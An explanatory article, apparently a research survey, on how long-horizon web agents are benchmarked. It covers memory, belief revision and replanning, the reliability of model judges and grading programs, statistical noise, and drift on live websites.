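Browser Use's *Best model for browser agents*, updated in October 2026, grades models against rubrics on a different set of 180 live tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 81.3 and GPT-6 Astra scored 77.9, but GPT-6 Astra was ahead by 2.1 points on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0. Both gaps are small enough to be chance, so a developer choosing between the two for web work might reasonably compare prices instead. On the live sites, GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.92 and took 14.3 minutes per task, while GPT-6 Astra cost $10.77 and took 8.7 minutes.

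## Are memory and revision tested?

An agent can fail a long task because it lost a fact it needed, kept relying on a claim that later pages contradicted, or stuck to a plan that had stopped working. A final score does not distinguish these failures, although a developer would fix each one differently.

### Three abilities in one score

Memory here means keeping a fact until the agent needs it. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe an agent on a simulated shopping site that had to report the total of the latest cancelled order. It opened the order history and correctly read the total, $365.42. After moving on to the video games page, it behaved as if it had never seen the figure and went back to look for it.

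Belief revision means dropping a conclusion when the evidence turns against it. *Lost in the Maze* (Yen, Paranjape and colleagues, 2025) describes a BrowseComp task in which an agent had to identify someone from clues about a job, a child and a debut single. The agent soon narrowed its search to Filipina actresses and was still searching for them at its 49th query. The answer was the Kenyan actor Nick Mutuma, whose Wikipedia page had appeared in its search results.

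Replanning means changing the plan when an approach fails or the user changes the request. In an example from *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University, then adds while the agent is working that the trip starts at Randyland, elsewhere in Pittsburgh. One agent changed the starting point on the map site and computed both routes again. Another left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong trip.

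A two-hop HotpotQA question barely tests memory or revision. The agent has one name to remember and little room for a second plan. The two paragraphs behind the question agree with each other, so the agent seldom has to correct what it learned in the first hop. The request also never changes.

An agent's overall completion rate can also hide a weakness in one ability. Suppose a task requires remembering, replanning and revising beliefs, and success at each is independent. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time at remembering and 95% at replanning, but only 55% at revising its beliefs, will complete 50% of such tasks. An agent that succeeds 79% of the time at each will complete 49%. If nothing on the web misled them, so that they had no beliefs to revise, the first agent would complete 90% of tasks and the second 62%.

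### Keeping the context short

Yen and colleagues ran several search harnesses on 300 BrowseComp questions to find out why the harnesses failed. In their version of ReAct, each search added the full text of up to ten web pages to the context, which soon filled up. Search-o1 summarises the pages first, so its context lasts longer, but it usually ran out of turns. Hugging Face's Open Deep Research, in which one agent manages another, often stopped early, and it used no tools in 10% of its runs.

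Their own harness, SLIM, makes three changes. A search returns only titles, addresses and short snippets. A separate browsing tool opens a chosen page and returns the section most relevant to the agent's query. After a fixed number of turns, the model replaces the whole run so far in its context with a summary.

The table shows results with OpenAI's o3 as the model.

| Harness | Turns allowed | Score (%) | Tool calls per question | Cost per question |
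|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0 | 17.0 | 0 | $0.08 |
| ReAct | 10 | 7.0 | 3 | $0.16 |
| Open Deep Research | 20 | 20.0 | 8 | $0.49 |
| Search-o1 | 50 | 48.3 | 306 | $1.27 |
| Search-o1 | 100 | 55.7 | 457 | $2.23 |
| SLIM | 50 | 45.0 | 36 | $0.52 |
| SLIM | 150 | 56.0 | 76 | $1.24 |

o3 did worse with ReAct than with no tools, so a bad harness can more than cancel the benefit of searching. At about the same cost, SLIM beat Search-o1 by 8 points, which is close to the margin of error for 300 questions. Search-o1 matched SLIM's score when its budget was almost doubled. SLIM's clearest advantage is therefore efficiency, since it reached the same score with a sixth of the tool calls. The 2026 conference version of *Lost in the Maze* reports a larger gain with a smaller model, GLM-4.7 Flash, which scored 10 points higher with SLIM than with Search-o1 at a third of the cost.

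These comparisons don't show how much the summaries helped, because SLIM also changes how the agent searches and reads. Much of its gain could come from reading fewer irrelevant pages. The LoHoSearch experiment changed only the context management, and it found that summaries helped on BrowseComp but discarding everything helped slightly more.

Yen and colleagues also used fixed rules and a model judge to label what went wrong in each run. In 30.7% of SLIM's runs, the correct answer appeared in what the agent had seen, but the agent didn't use it. SLIM failed on 44% of the questions, so these runs make up about 70% of its failures. Some of them are probably failures of belief revision, though they look like failures of memory. An agent that has mistakenly settled on looking for a Filipina actress could pass over a Kenyan actor's page even if it could recall that page perfectly.

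The label "confirmation bias" is the closest this analysis comes to measuring belief revision. A run gets the label if at least half of its searches pursue wrong candidates because of misleading early signs. The rate was 9.7% for SLIM and 9.3% for Search-o1 at a similar cost, so SLIM's tidier context doesn't seem to have made the agent quicker to abandon a bad lead. But the threshold is high enough that an agent could spend 40% of its searches on the wrong person without getting the label.

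The SLIM harness declined to answer 27.7% of the questions, compared with 4.3% for the Search-o1 harness. So SLIM answered about 16% of the questions incorrectly and Search-o1 about 47%, a much larger difference than the 8 points between their scores.

Replacing the history with summaries is risky because, as Hu, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAM*, information can seem unimportant when an agent first sees it and become critical later. Their system also replaces older parts of a run with short notes, but it keeps the full text outside the context. When the agent needs a detail, it picks the notes that look relevant and has a second model extract the detail from the stored text. This works only if a note gives the agent a reason to look there. MEM1 and MemAgent overwrite their memories, so they can't recover lost details this way.

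### Remembering earlier tasks

An agent can also remember things from one task to the next. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this long-term memory, as opposed to the short-term memory used within a task. On the Xbox errand, the agent keeps the first shop's price in short-term memory, while its long-term memory might hold the fact, learned on an errand last week, that the third shop's search box rarely finds anything.

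Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LongMemEval-V2*, test long-term memory with 451 questions about customised copies of a shop, its administration pages, a forum and a business software site. The questions cover what pages contain, how they change after an action, how to carry out common procedures and which problems keep recurring. Others contain a false assumption that the system has to spot. One question asks which button appears at the top right of the form for reporting an incident but not on the form for requesting a change. (The answer is "Resolve".)

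The evidence for each question is in recordings of either 100 or about 500 agent runs on these sites. The larger histories contain about 115 million tokens. A memory system takes in the runs one after another, then receives a question and returns up to 200,000 tokens of evidence. The same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, writes every answer, so differences in the scores come from the memory system.

Without any evidence, the small model got 1.3% of questions right. A basic system that looked up similar passages raised this to 42.8% with the shorter histories. The best system, built by Wu and colleagues, stores the runs as files and has a coding agent search them. It scored 74.9% and took 108 seconds per question. With the larger histories, which are almost five times as long, it still scored 70.1%. It did much worse on recurring problems, scoring 48.3% even with the shorter histories.

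LongMemEval-V2 is a less extreme test of long-horizon work than its huge histories suggest, because the average question needs evidence from only 1.4 runs. Finding the right run among hundreds is hard, but it is a different problem from keeping track of many facts that affect one another. The benchmark also supplies the question, whereas an agent in the middle of a task has to realise for itself that something it saw earlier now matters.

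Wu and colleagues concede that recorded histories may not capture how an agent's own behaviour changes. GPT-5-mini produced 73% of the recordings, and they stay the same regardless of what a memory system stores. A live agent that remembered the third shop's faulty search box would browse by category instead, see different pages and make different mistakes. If it remembered something false, it might avoid a good page for weeks and never discover the error.

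Two related tests each avoid one of these limits. AMA-Bench uses questions about a single recorded run, so it comes closer to testing memory within a task. MemoryArena gives agents sequences of interdependent tasks and scores their success, so memory can affect what the agent does. But a success rate again combines the effects of memory with those of planning and everything else.

### When the user changes the request

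Zou and colleagues built their benchmark, InterruptBench, from the 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite. For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an altered first request and a later message that restores the original one. The message adds a missing detail, corrects a wrong one or removes an unnecessary one. The researchers ran the agent on the altered request alone, then replayed the run and inserted the message 60% of the way through.

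The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by four of the six models, calculated from the published counts. In each cell, the first figure is for runs that never received the message and the second is for runs that did.

| Model | Detail added | Detail corrected | Detail removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 → 55 | 2 → 54 | 30 → 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 → 44 | 4 → 41 | 26 → 39 |
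| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 → 38 | 5 → 37 | 18 → 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12 → 30 | 2 → 26 | 16 → 30 |

The models used the new information, and most of the successes came within ten actions of the message. The tasks also have a flaw. In the first figures, Opus completed 30% of the tasks in the last column without learning that a requirement no longer applied, even though every message was supposed to be essential. Either the extra requirement often made no difference to the answer, or Opus ignored it.

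Zou and colleagues conclude that interruptions are a persistent difficulty, but their experiment doesn't measure how much interruptions lower performance. To measure that, they would need to run the same agents on the same tasks with the full request given at the start. The tasks come from WebArena, where frontier agents complete roughly half of them. Opus's 52 to 55% could therefore reflect the ordinary difficulty of the tasks, and the interruption may have had almost no effect.

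A second experiment comes closer to testing memory and revision. The researchers spread the changes over three messages of different kinds, so the final request was still the original one. Opus completed 41.8% of the tasks, about 13 points lower than when it received one added detail. Sonnet completed 41.2%, only 3 points lower, and Haiku's score hardly changed. Opus's lead over Sonnet shrank from 11 points to 0.6. With 165 tasks, some of this could be chance, and the agents may have had fewer steps left after the last message. But the results suggest that a test with a fixed request may not show which agent copes best with a user who keeps changing the request.

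The interruptions are also fairly mild. An agent could make at most 30 model calls per task, less than half the average for GPT-5.4 on Odysseys, and the messages weren't meant to invalidate work already done, as real changes often do. If a user decides halfway through the Xbox errand that a black console would be fine, the agent has to reconsider every offer it rejected for its colour.

### Where long runs break down

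Wang and colleagues built the HORIZON benchmark to find the task length at which agents start to fail. They define a task's horizon as the fewest useful actions that could complete it, so an agent's unnecessary actions don't add to the horizon. By their count, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions.

The web part of HORIZON joins several WebArena tasks into one, using only tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed. In one combined task, the agent must find customers' opinions of a brush and the totals of two orders. Success rates collapsed for both GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 after only a few tasks were joined.

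Since the agent could do each part separately, the collapse suggests that it struggled to keep track of several tasks at once. But some of the drop may have a simpler cause, since an agent that completes a task once may not complete it every time. If its real success rate on the chosen tasks were 80%, it would finish only 51% of three-task combinations even with a perfect memory. The parts, like MEM1's joined questions, also don't depend on one another.

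A model judge sorted the failures in HORIZON's four areas (websites, operating systems, databases and robot simulations) into seven categories. Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures dominate as tasks get longer. Their published breakdown only weakly supports the claim about memory, because the two memory categories made up less than 27.5% of failures, a figure that also includes false assumptions.

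The labels may understate the role of memory, though. Wang and colleagues say that one run can involve several kinds of failure, but their published shares add up to 100%, which suggests that they gave each run only one label. If an agent planned badly because it had forgotten a requirement, the run may be counted only as a planning failure.

An agent's memory can fail in two ways. Either the information has dropped out of the context window, or it is still there and the agent ignores it, as when an agent applies a "new only" filter and later adds a renewed item to the cart. A larger context window would help with the first kind of failure but could make the second worse.

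### Evidence that is plausible but wrong

Researchers do test belief revision outside the browser. *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating* (2026) describes three such tests for language models. Belief-R checks whether a model withdraws a conclusion when it should and otherwise keeps it. BeliefTrack scores how a model updates and preserves beliefs as evidence arrives, and BayesBench compares a model's beliefs at each turn with those derived from probability theory.

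*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) examines a subtler case, in which a belief loses its support but nothing contradicts it. On the Xbox errand, a shop might say that it listed a price by mistake. The agent should stop relying on that price, but it doesn't yet know the right one.

A browsing agent has to decide where to look next, unlike a model that is given its evidence in a prompt, so a false belief can also lead it away from the pages that would correct it. The agent may also have made other decisions based on that belief. If it skipped more expensive offers in two shops because of a mistaken price, it has to go back to them after correcting the price. The share of mistakes an agent repairs on a long task therefore depends partly on whether it can trace which decisions each one affected.

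Among browser-based tests, the decision tasks of Sakib and colleagues come closest to testing revision, because the obvious choice is often wrong. But the score is based on the evidence pages visited and the final decision, so an agent that changed its mind gets the same credit as one that suspected the truth from the start. Searches of recent papers found no browsing benchmark that requires an agent to retract a belief formed from plausible but wrong early evidence, though one may exist.

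The Xbox errand could become such a test. The first shop would offer a new white console at a very low price, and the user would also ask for the delivery time of the cheapest offer. The delivery page, which the agent opens near the end, would show that the console is refurbished in half of the tasks and new in the other half. An agent that never revises its beliefs would fail the first half, and one that distrusts every bargain would fail the second.

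Researchers could then separate the three abilities. If reminding the agent of the other offers prevented most failures, the problem would be memory. An agent that rejected the refurbished console but never returned to the offers it had skipped would have a problem with replanning. Researchers could also vary the number of steps between the first shop and the delivery page to see whether beliefs become harder to drop as the agent builds on them.

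It would also help to record the agent's beliefs as it searches. The search agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) states a probability at every step. On a question about whether the website WorldAtlas would adopt the name "Gulf of America" by a deadline, its estimate started at 0.5 and soon fell to 0.05. After the agent found President Trump's executive order, the estimate jumped to 0.65 and stayed there through seven steps of inconclusive searching. In one run, it later fell by 0.37 in a single step, during the agent's final round of reasoning. A test that recorded only the final forecast would have missed these changes. But asking an agent to state its beliefs may change how it searches, so researchers would also need to run the same tasks without asking.

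## How far can a score on a long task be trusted?

HotpotQA scores are easy to check because the test has a short grading script, thousands of questions and a fixed collection of articles. Longer tests usually lack all three. A model judge often does the grading, many tests have only a few hundred tasks, and live websites can change between runs.

### Agreement with people

Jang and colleagues tested whether a model judge could replace a human grader on Odysseys. They had people check 120 of Claude Opus 4.6's runs. They then compared a judge that gave a single verdict on the whole run with one that checked each rubric requirement separately and passed the run only if it met them all.

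The plain rate of agreement can be misleading here. If a judge and a person each passed 90% of runs at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

The single verdict matched the human one on 75.2% of runs, but chance alone would have given about 50%. Kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was therefore only 0.508. Grading each requirement separately raised the match to 92.6% and kappa to 0.849.

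A judge giving one verdict on the search for ten knee surgeons must look through up to 100 screenshots for the names, the open tabs, the spreadsheet and the summary, then decide how much a missing tab matters. Checking only whether the spreadsheet lists exactly ten surgeons is much easier. But part of the improvement may come from a difference in standards, because the human graders used the rubric while the single-verdict judge apparently worked only from the task's instructions.

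Splitting could also have made things worse, because every extra verdict is another chance for a mistake. The judge recognised 96% of the requirements that people said an agent had met. If its misses had been independent, it would have passed only about 78% of the runs that met all six requirements (0.96⁶). It actually passed 97% of fully successful runs, so most of its misses must have come in runs that failed anyway.

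The choice of judge changed the order of the models. Across all 200 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led GPT-5.4 by 25.0% to 21.5% when the judge gave a single verdict on each task. When the judge checked each requirement separately, GPT-5.4 led by 33.5% to 31.0%. Both gaps are small enough to be chance, but a leaderboard would still have ranked one model above the other.

### Judges that pass too much

Model judges tend to be lenient. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) found that some judges caught as few as half of the failed runs. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that the judge from Online-Mind2Web passed 22% of the failures in one set of browsing runs and 40% in another.

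This matters most on hard tests, where there are many failures to pass by mistake. If an agent truly succeeds on a share *s* of tasks, and the judge misses a share *m* of successes and passes a share *f* of failures, then

measured score = *s*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *s*)*f*.

On the first set, that judge had *m* = 0.33 and *f* = 0.22. At those rates, an agent that completes 10% of tasks would score 26.5%, and one that completes 40% would score 40%. A real gap of 30 points would shrink to 13.5. If the judge were more lenient with one agent's style of reporting than with another's, it could also rank them in the wrong order.

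Rosset and colleagues built a stricter judge, the Universal Verifier, which picks out the most relevant screenshots for each requirement. On the first set, it passed only 1% of failed runs but rejected 32% of successful ones. It would score the two imaginary agents at about 8% and 28%, making the gap between them clearer but understating both success rates. On real runs by GPT-5, WebVoyager's own judge passed 90.6% and the Universal Verifier passed 71.0%. The true success rate is probably between the two.

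A score also depends on how a model writes the rubric. Rosset and colleagues found that models often add requirements the user never stated, or take points off several times for one early mistake. They therefore have the model write the rubric before it sees the run, so it can't fit the requirements to what the agent did.

Human judgments aren't a perfect standard either. On the second set of runs, annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of only 0.53 to 0.57, about the same as their agreement with the Universal Verifier (0.58). Some disagreements are about what a user would accept. If someone asks for a table through Resy and the agent books it through OpenTable, Rosset and colleagues would usually count that as a success. Annotators also miss failures. After seeing the Universal Verifier's reasons, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure, though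 some annotators may simply have deferred to it.

### Errors in grading programs

A program that inspects the result directly can do better than a model judge looking at screenshots. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program and a model judge used the same checklist on 120 finished tasks. The program matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, and the model judge matched it on 95. But a program needs access to the underlying data, which a benchmark's developers don't have on someone else's website. The developers also have to anticipate every acceptable result.

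Grading programs can mark successful runs as failures. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed the runs that the grading program had marked as failures when GPT-5.5 attempted all 165 tasks in each of four set-ups. In each set-up, 9 to 14 of these runs had succeeded, and correcting them raised the scores by 5.5 to 8.5 points.

The grading errors also distorted a comparison between two set-ups. Raising the step limit from 15 to 25 seemed to reduce successes from 49 to 43, which might have led a developer to conclude that extra steps did harm. After the corrections, the numbers were 58 and 57.

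In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked 150 failures from five benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% interval 10.4 to 22.0%). WebArena, for example, had failed an agent that correctly listed five book recommendations. The researchers found no wrong verdicts in 24 runs on WorkArena, which checks records in business software, but with so few runs the true rate could be as high as 14%.

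Both audits looked only at failures, so they could only raise scores. *Veritas* (2026) looked for errors in both directions and found that 27 of 82 grading programs in a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam accepted a wrong result or rejected a right one. In DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, 36 of 106 grading programs gave full marks to a correct solution after part of it was removed. Not all of these faults will have changed a published score, because an agent may never produce a result that exposes them.

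HotpotQA's exact match also rejects good answers, such as "Greenwich Village" when the reference answer adds "New York City". A reader can spot that error by comparing two short strings, but finding a scoring error in a long agent run may require reading dozens of screenshots.

### Tracing a wrong answer back

LongSearchEval, the October 2026 benchmark from Liu and colleagues, uses a model judge instead of reference answers. The judge turns the task into a rubric, divides the agent's response into separate answers and opens only the pages the agent cited. An answer is correct if those pages support every requirement that applies to it. If none of the pages load, the answer usually counts as unverifiable rather than wrong.

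A human reviewer checked 946 answers from the 16 models' runs on 100 tasks and agreed with the judge on 94.5% (κ = 0.90). On a sample of 172 answers, a second reviewer agreed with the first on 93.0%, about the same rate as the judge. The reviewers kept the judge's division of each response into answers, so they couldn't catch mistakes in that division. The method also tests whether a page supports an answer, not whether the page is right, so an agent that relies on an outdated price list can get full credit.

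The judge writes a new rubric for every run, even when two models attempt the same task. Each of the 100 tasks had 16 rubrics. All 16 required the same number of answers in 87 tasks, but they had the same number of strict requirements in only one task. Some of the difference between two models' scores may therefore come from the rubrics.

In a second stage, two judges went through each run and flagged steps whose content seemed to conflict with the task's requirements. They flagged 6,545 steps and were able to link 3,664 of them to a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues warn that these links don't identify what caused the wrong answers.

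In one of their examples, an agent opened a page that listed a graphics processor at $3.09 an hour and a version with 80 gigabytes of memory at $3.18. Its final answer priced the 80-gigabyte version at $3.09. The link points to the step where the agent saw the page, but opening the page was sensible and the page had the right price. The agent mixed up the two prices at some later point.

Human reviewers also checked 2,642 steps from 100 runs for explicit misreadings or wrong commitments. They found none, although the automatic judges had flagged 349 of those steps. The review excluded the writing of final answers, so perhaps most of the mistakes happened there, or perhaps the reviewers' definition of a mistake was too narrow.

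The links can still help a developer find the relevant part of a long run. In the same runs, 311 of 317 links joined a step and an answer that shared a concrete detail, such as a name or a price. But the developer has to read that part to tell whether the agent lost information or relied on something false.

### What 200 tasks can show

Even with perfect grading, a score from a small set of tasks is uncertain. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, the 95% margin of error is roughly

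1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

Opus 4.6 scored 44.5% on the 200 Odysseys tasks. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.445 × 0.555 / 200), or about 7 points, so the interval runs from about 38% to 51%. Reducing the margin to one point, which HotpotQA's development set nearly achieves, would take about 9,500 tasks. At half an hour and $2.50 per run, testing one agent on that many tasks would take about 4,700 hours of running time and cost about $24,000.

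Comparing two agents on the same tasks helps because both face the same easy and hard ones, but it often doesn't settle which agent is better. In LongSearchEval, GPT-6.1-Sol scored 68.80 and GPT-6-Luna-Pro 65.88, a gap of 2.92 points. To see how much this gap depended on the choice of tasks, Liu and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculated it. They did this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results ran from −5.67 to 11.99, so Luna-Pro could easily be the better model. The 14.67-point gap between GLM-5 and GLM-4.7-Flash is much more secure, with an interval of 8.41 to 20.82.

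Noise in long-task scores also makes it harder to find out whether HotpotQA predicts them. Suppose that the true scores of several leading agents have a standard deviation of 3 points, and that the 200-task test adds a random error of 3.5. Even if HotpotQA tracked the true scores perfectly, its correlation with the measured ones would be only

√(3² / (3² + 3.5²)) ≈ 0.65.

If the true scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation would be 0.94. (Both figures are a little low because agents tested on the same tasks share part of the error.) A weak correlation among similar agents is therefore poor evidence against HotpotQA.

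### Running the same agent twice

An agent can also get different results on the same task. On an expense claim in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that across four tasks, 42% of the set-ups tested finished in some runs but not in others.

The most thorough measurement of how much scores vary between runs comes from programming. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their agent set-ups ten times on the same 500 tasks. A set-up's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied when the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words. Small differences early in a run led to different approaches.

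One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on average. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. For someone who gives an agent the same task every week, the last figure may matter most, and measuring it requires more than one run per task.

Repeating runs on the same tasks reduces only part of the sampling error. That agent's score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points from run to run, while the formula for a single run on 500 tasks gives a total sampling error of 2.1. About half of the variance therefore comes from the choice of tasks, which repetition doesn't change. Ten runs on the same tasks would cut the 95% margin from about 4.2 points to 3.1. A single run on 5,000 tasks would take the same number of attempts and cut it to 1.3, although writing good long tasks is also expensive.

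Repeating runs works better for testing only whether a change improves an agent on a given set of tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain on those 500 tasks takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. If web agents' scores vary as much between runs, detecting a 2-point gain on a 200-task benchmark would take more than 20 full runs.

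Changing the harness can affect a score much more than this random variation does. Doubling the step limit on Odysseys raised Opus 4.6's score by 32 points, more than four times the margin of error. On WebArena-Lite, Qwen3.5-9B completed 31 tasks instead of 23 when Gan and colleagues added a step that checked the result of each action and updated a written memory. A published score therefore describes a model together with its harness, and two models' scores are hard to compare if their harnesses differ.

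### Websites that change or block the agent

Tasks on live websites go out of date. According to *WebForge* (2026), one research team found that 12% of a sample of Mind2Web tasks had expired within a year. Other tasks become impossible because a site blocks automated visitors. Dong and colleagues audited 23 failures on AssistantBench, a set of questions about the open web, and attributed 5 to broken tasks. The causes included search engines that no longer worked and tests meant to keep out bots.

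Researchers deal with this in different ways, which makes their scores hard to compare. *Back to Basics* (2026) cut WebVoyager from 643 tasks to 536 and Online-Mind2Web from 300 to 280, leaving out tasks that were outdated or that no agent could complete from the researchers' network. An agent that completed 85% of the 536 WebVoyager tasks would score only 71% on the full set if it failed the other 107. The paper says that its scores aren't comparable with full-set scores, but other researchers are less careful. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) lists a score of 85.8% for one agent after its developers removed 8 tasks, and 87% for OpenAI's Operator after an unknown number were removed.

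Whether a site blocks an agent can depend on how researchers run the test. In *Back to Basics*, bot checks became more common as the number of requests from one address rose, so the researchers waited two minutes between runs on the same site. A team that ran hundreds of tasks at once might get a lower score with the same agent.

Pages that won't load also affect grading. Gemini 3.1 Pro came 13th of 16 on LongSearchEval with a score of 38.5. Counting all its unverifiable answers as correct would raise its score to 50.2, enough for eighth place if the other scores stayed the same. The Universal Verifier handles blocked sites by giving separate scores for the agent's work and the outcome. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page gets full credit for its work and none for the outcome. The work score is more useful for comparing agents, while the outcome score is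 closer to what a user cares about.

### What the remedies give up

Copies of websites, such as those in WebArena, avoid most of these problems but leave out much of what makes browsing difficult. *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* points out that events the agent didn't cause, such as a cookie banner or an expired session, occur mainly on real sites. *TimeWarp* (2026) adds back one kind of change by simulating past versions of websites, so researchers can test whether an agent copes with a redesign.

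A fixed collection of documents, as in BrowseComp-Plus, is cheaper and even easier to control. It suits experiments on search tools or memory, where the difference between two versions of an agent may be small. But the agent can only search and read, not fill in a form, and nothing it reads is newer than the collection.

Repeated runs on live sites keep all the realism, but they are expensive and correct only for random variation. If a judge is too lenient or a task is broken, the average of ten runs is more precise but still wrong. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark of 420 tasks on live sites, reports the variation between runs and uses relative dates such as "next week" instead of fixed ones so that tasks stay valid for longer. It still warns that absolute scores will drift.

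Maintenance can slow the drift. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) lets agents choose their own sources, so losing one site matters less, and it promises to replace tasks that stop working. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) adds regular manual checks and an archive of every version of its benchmark. But once the tasks have changed, comparing an agent's scores on the old and new versions no longer shows directly whether the agent has improved.

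The fairest way to compare two agents on live sites is to run both on the same tasks in the same week, from the same kind of network and with the same judge, so that a broken page usually lowers both scores. Those scores may mean little a year later, but the difference between them can still be sound. Researchers could first test on a copied site whether a change to an agent makes a small difference, then run the old and new versions side by side on live sites to see whether the difference remains despite cookie banners and blocked pages.
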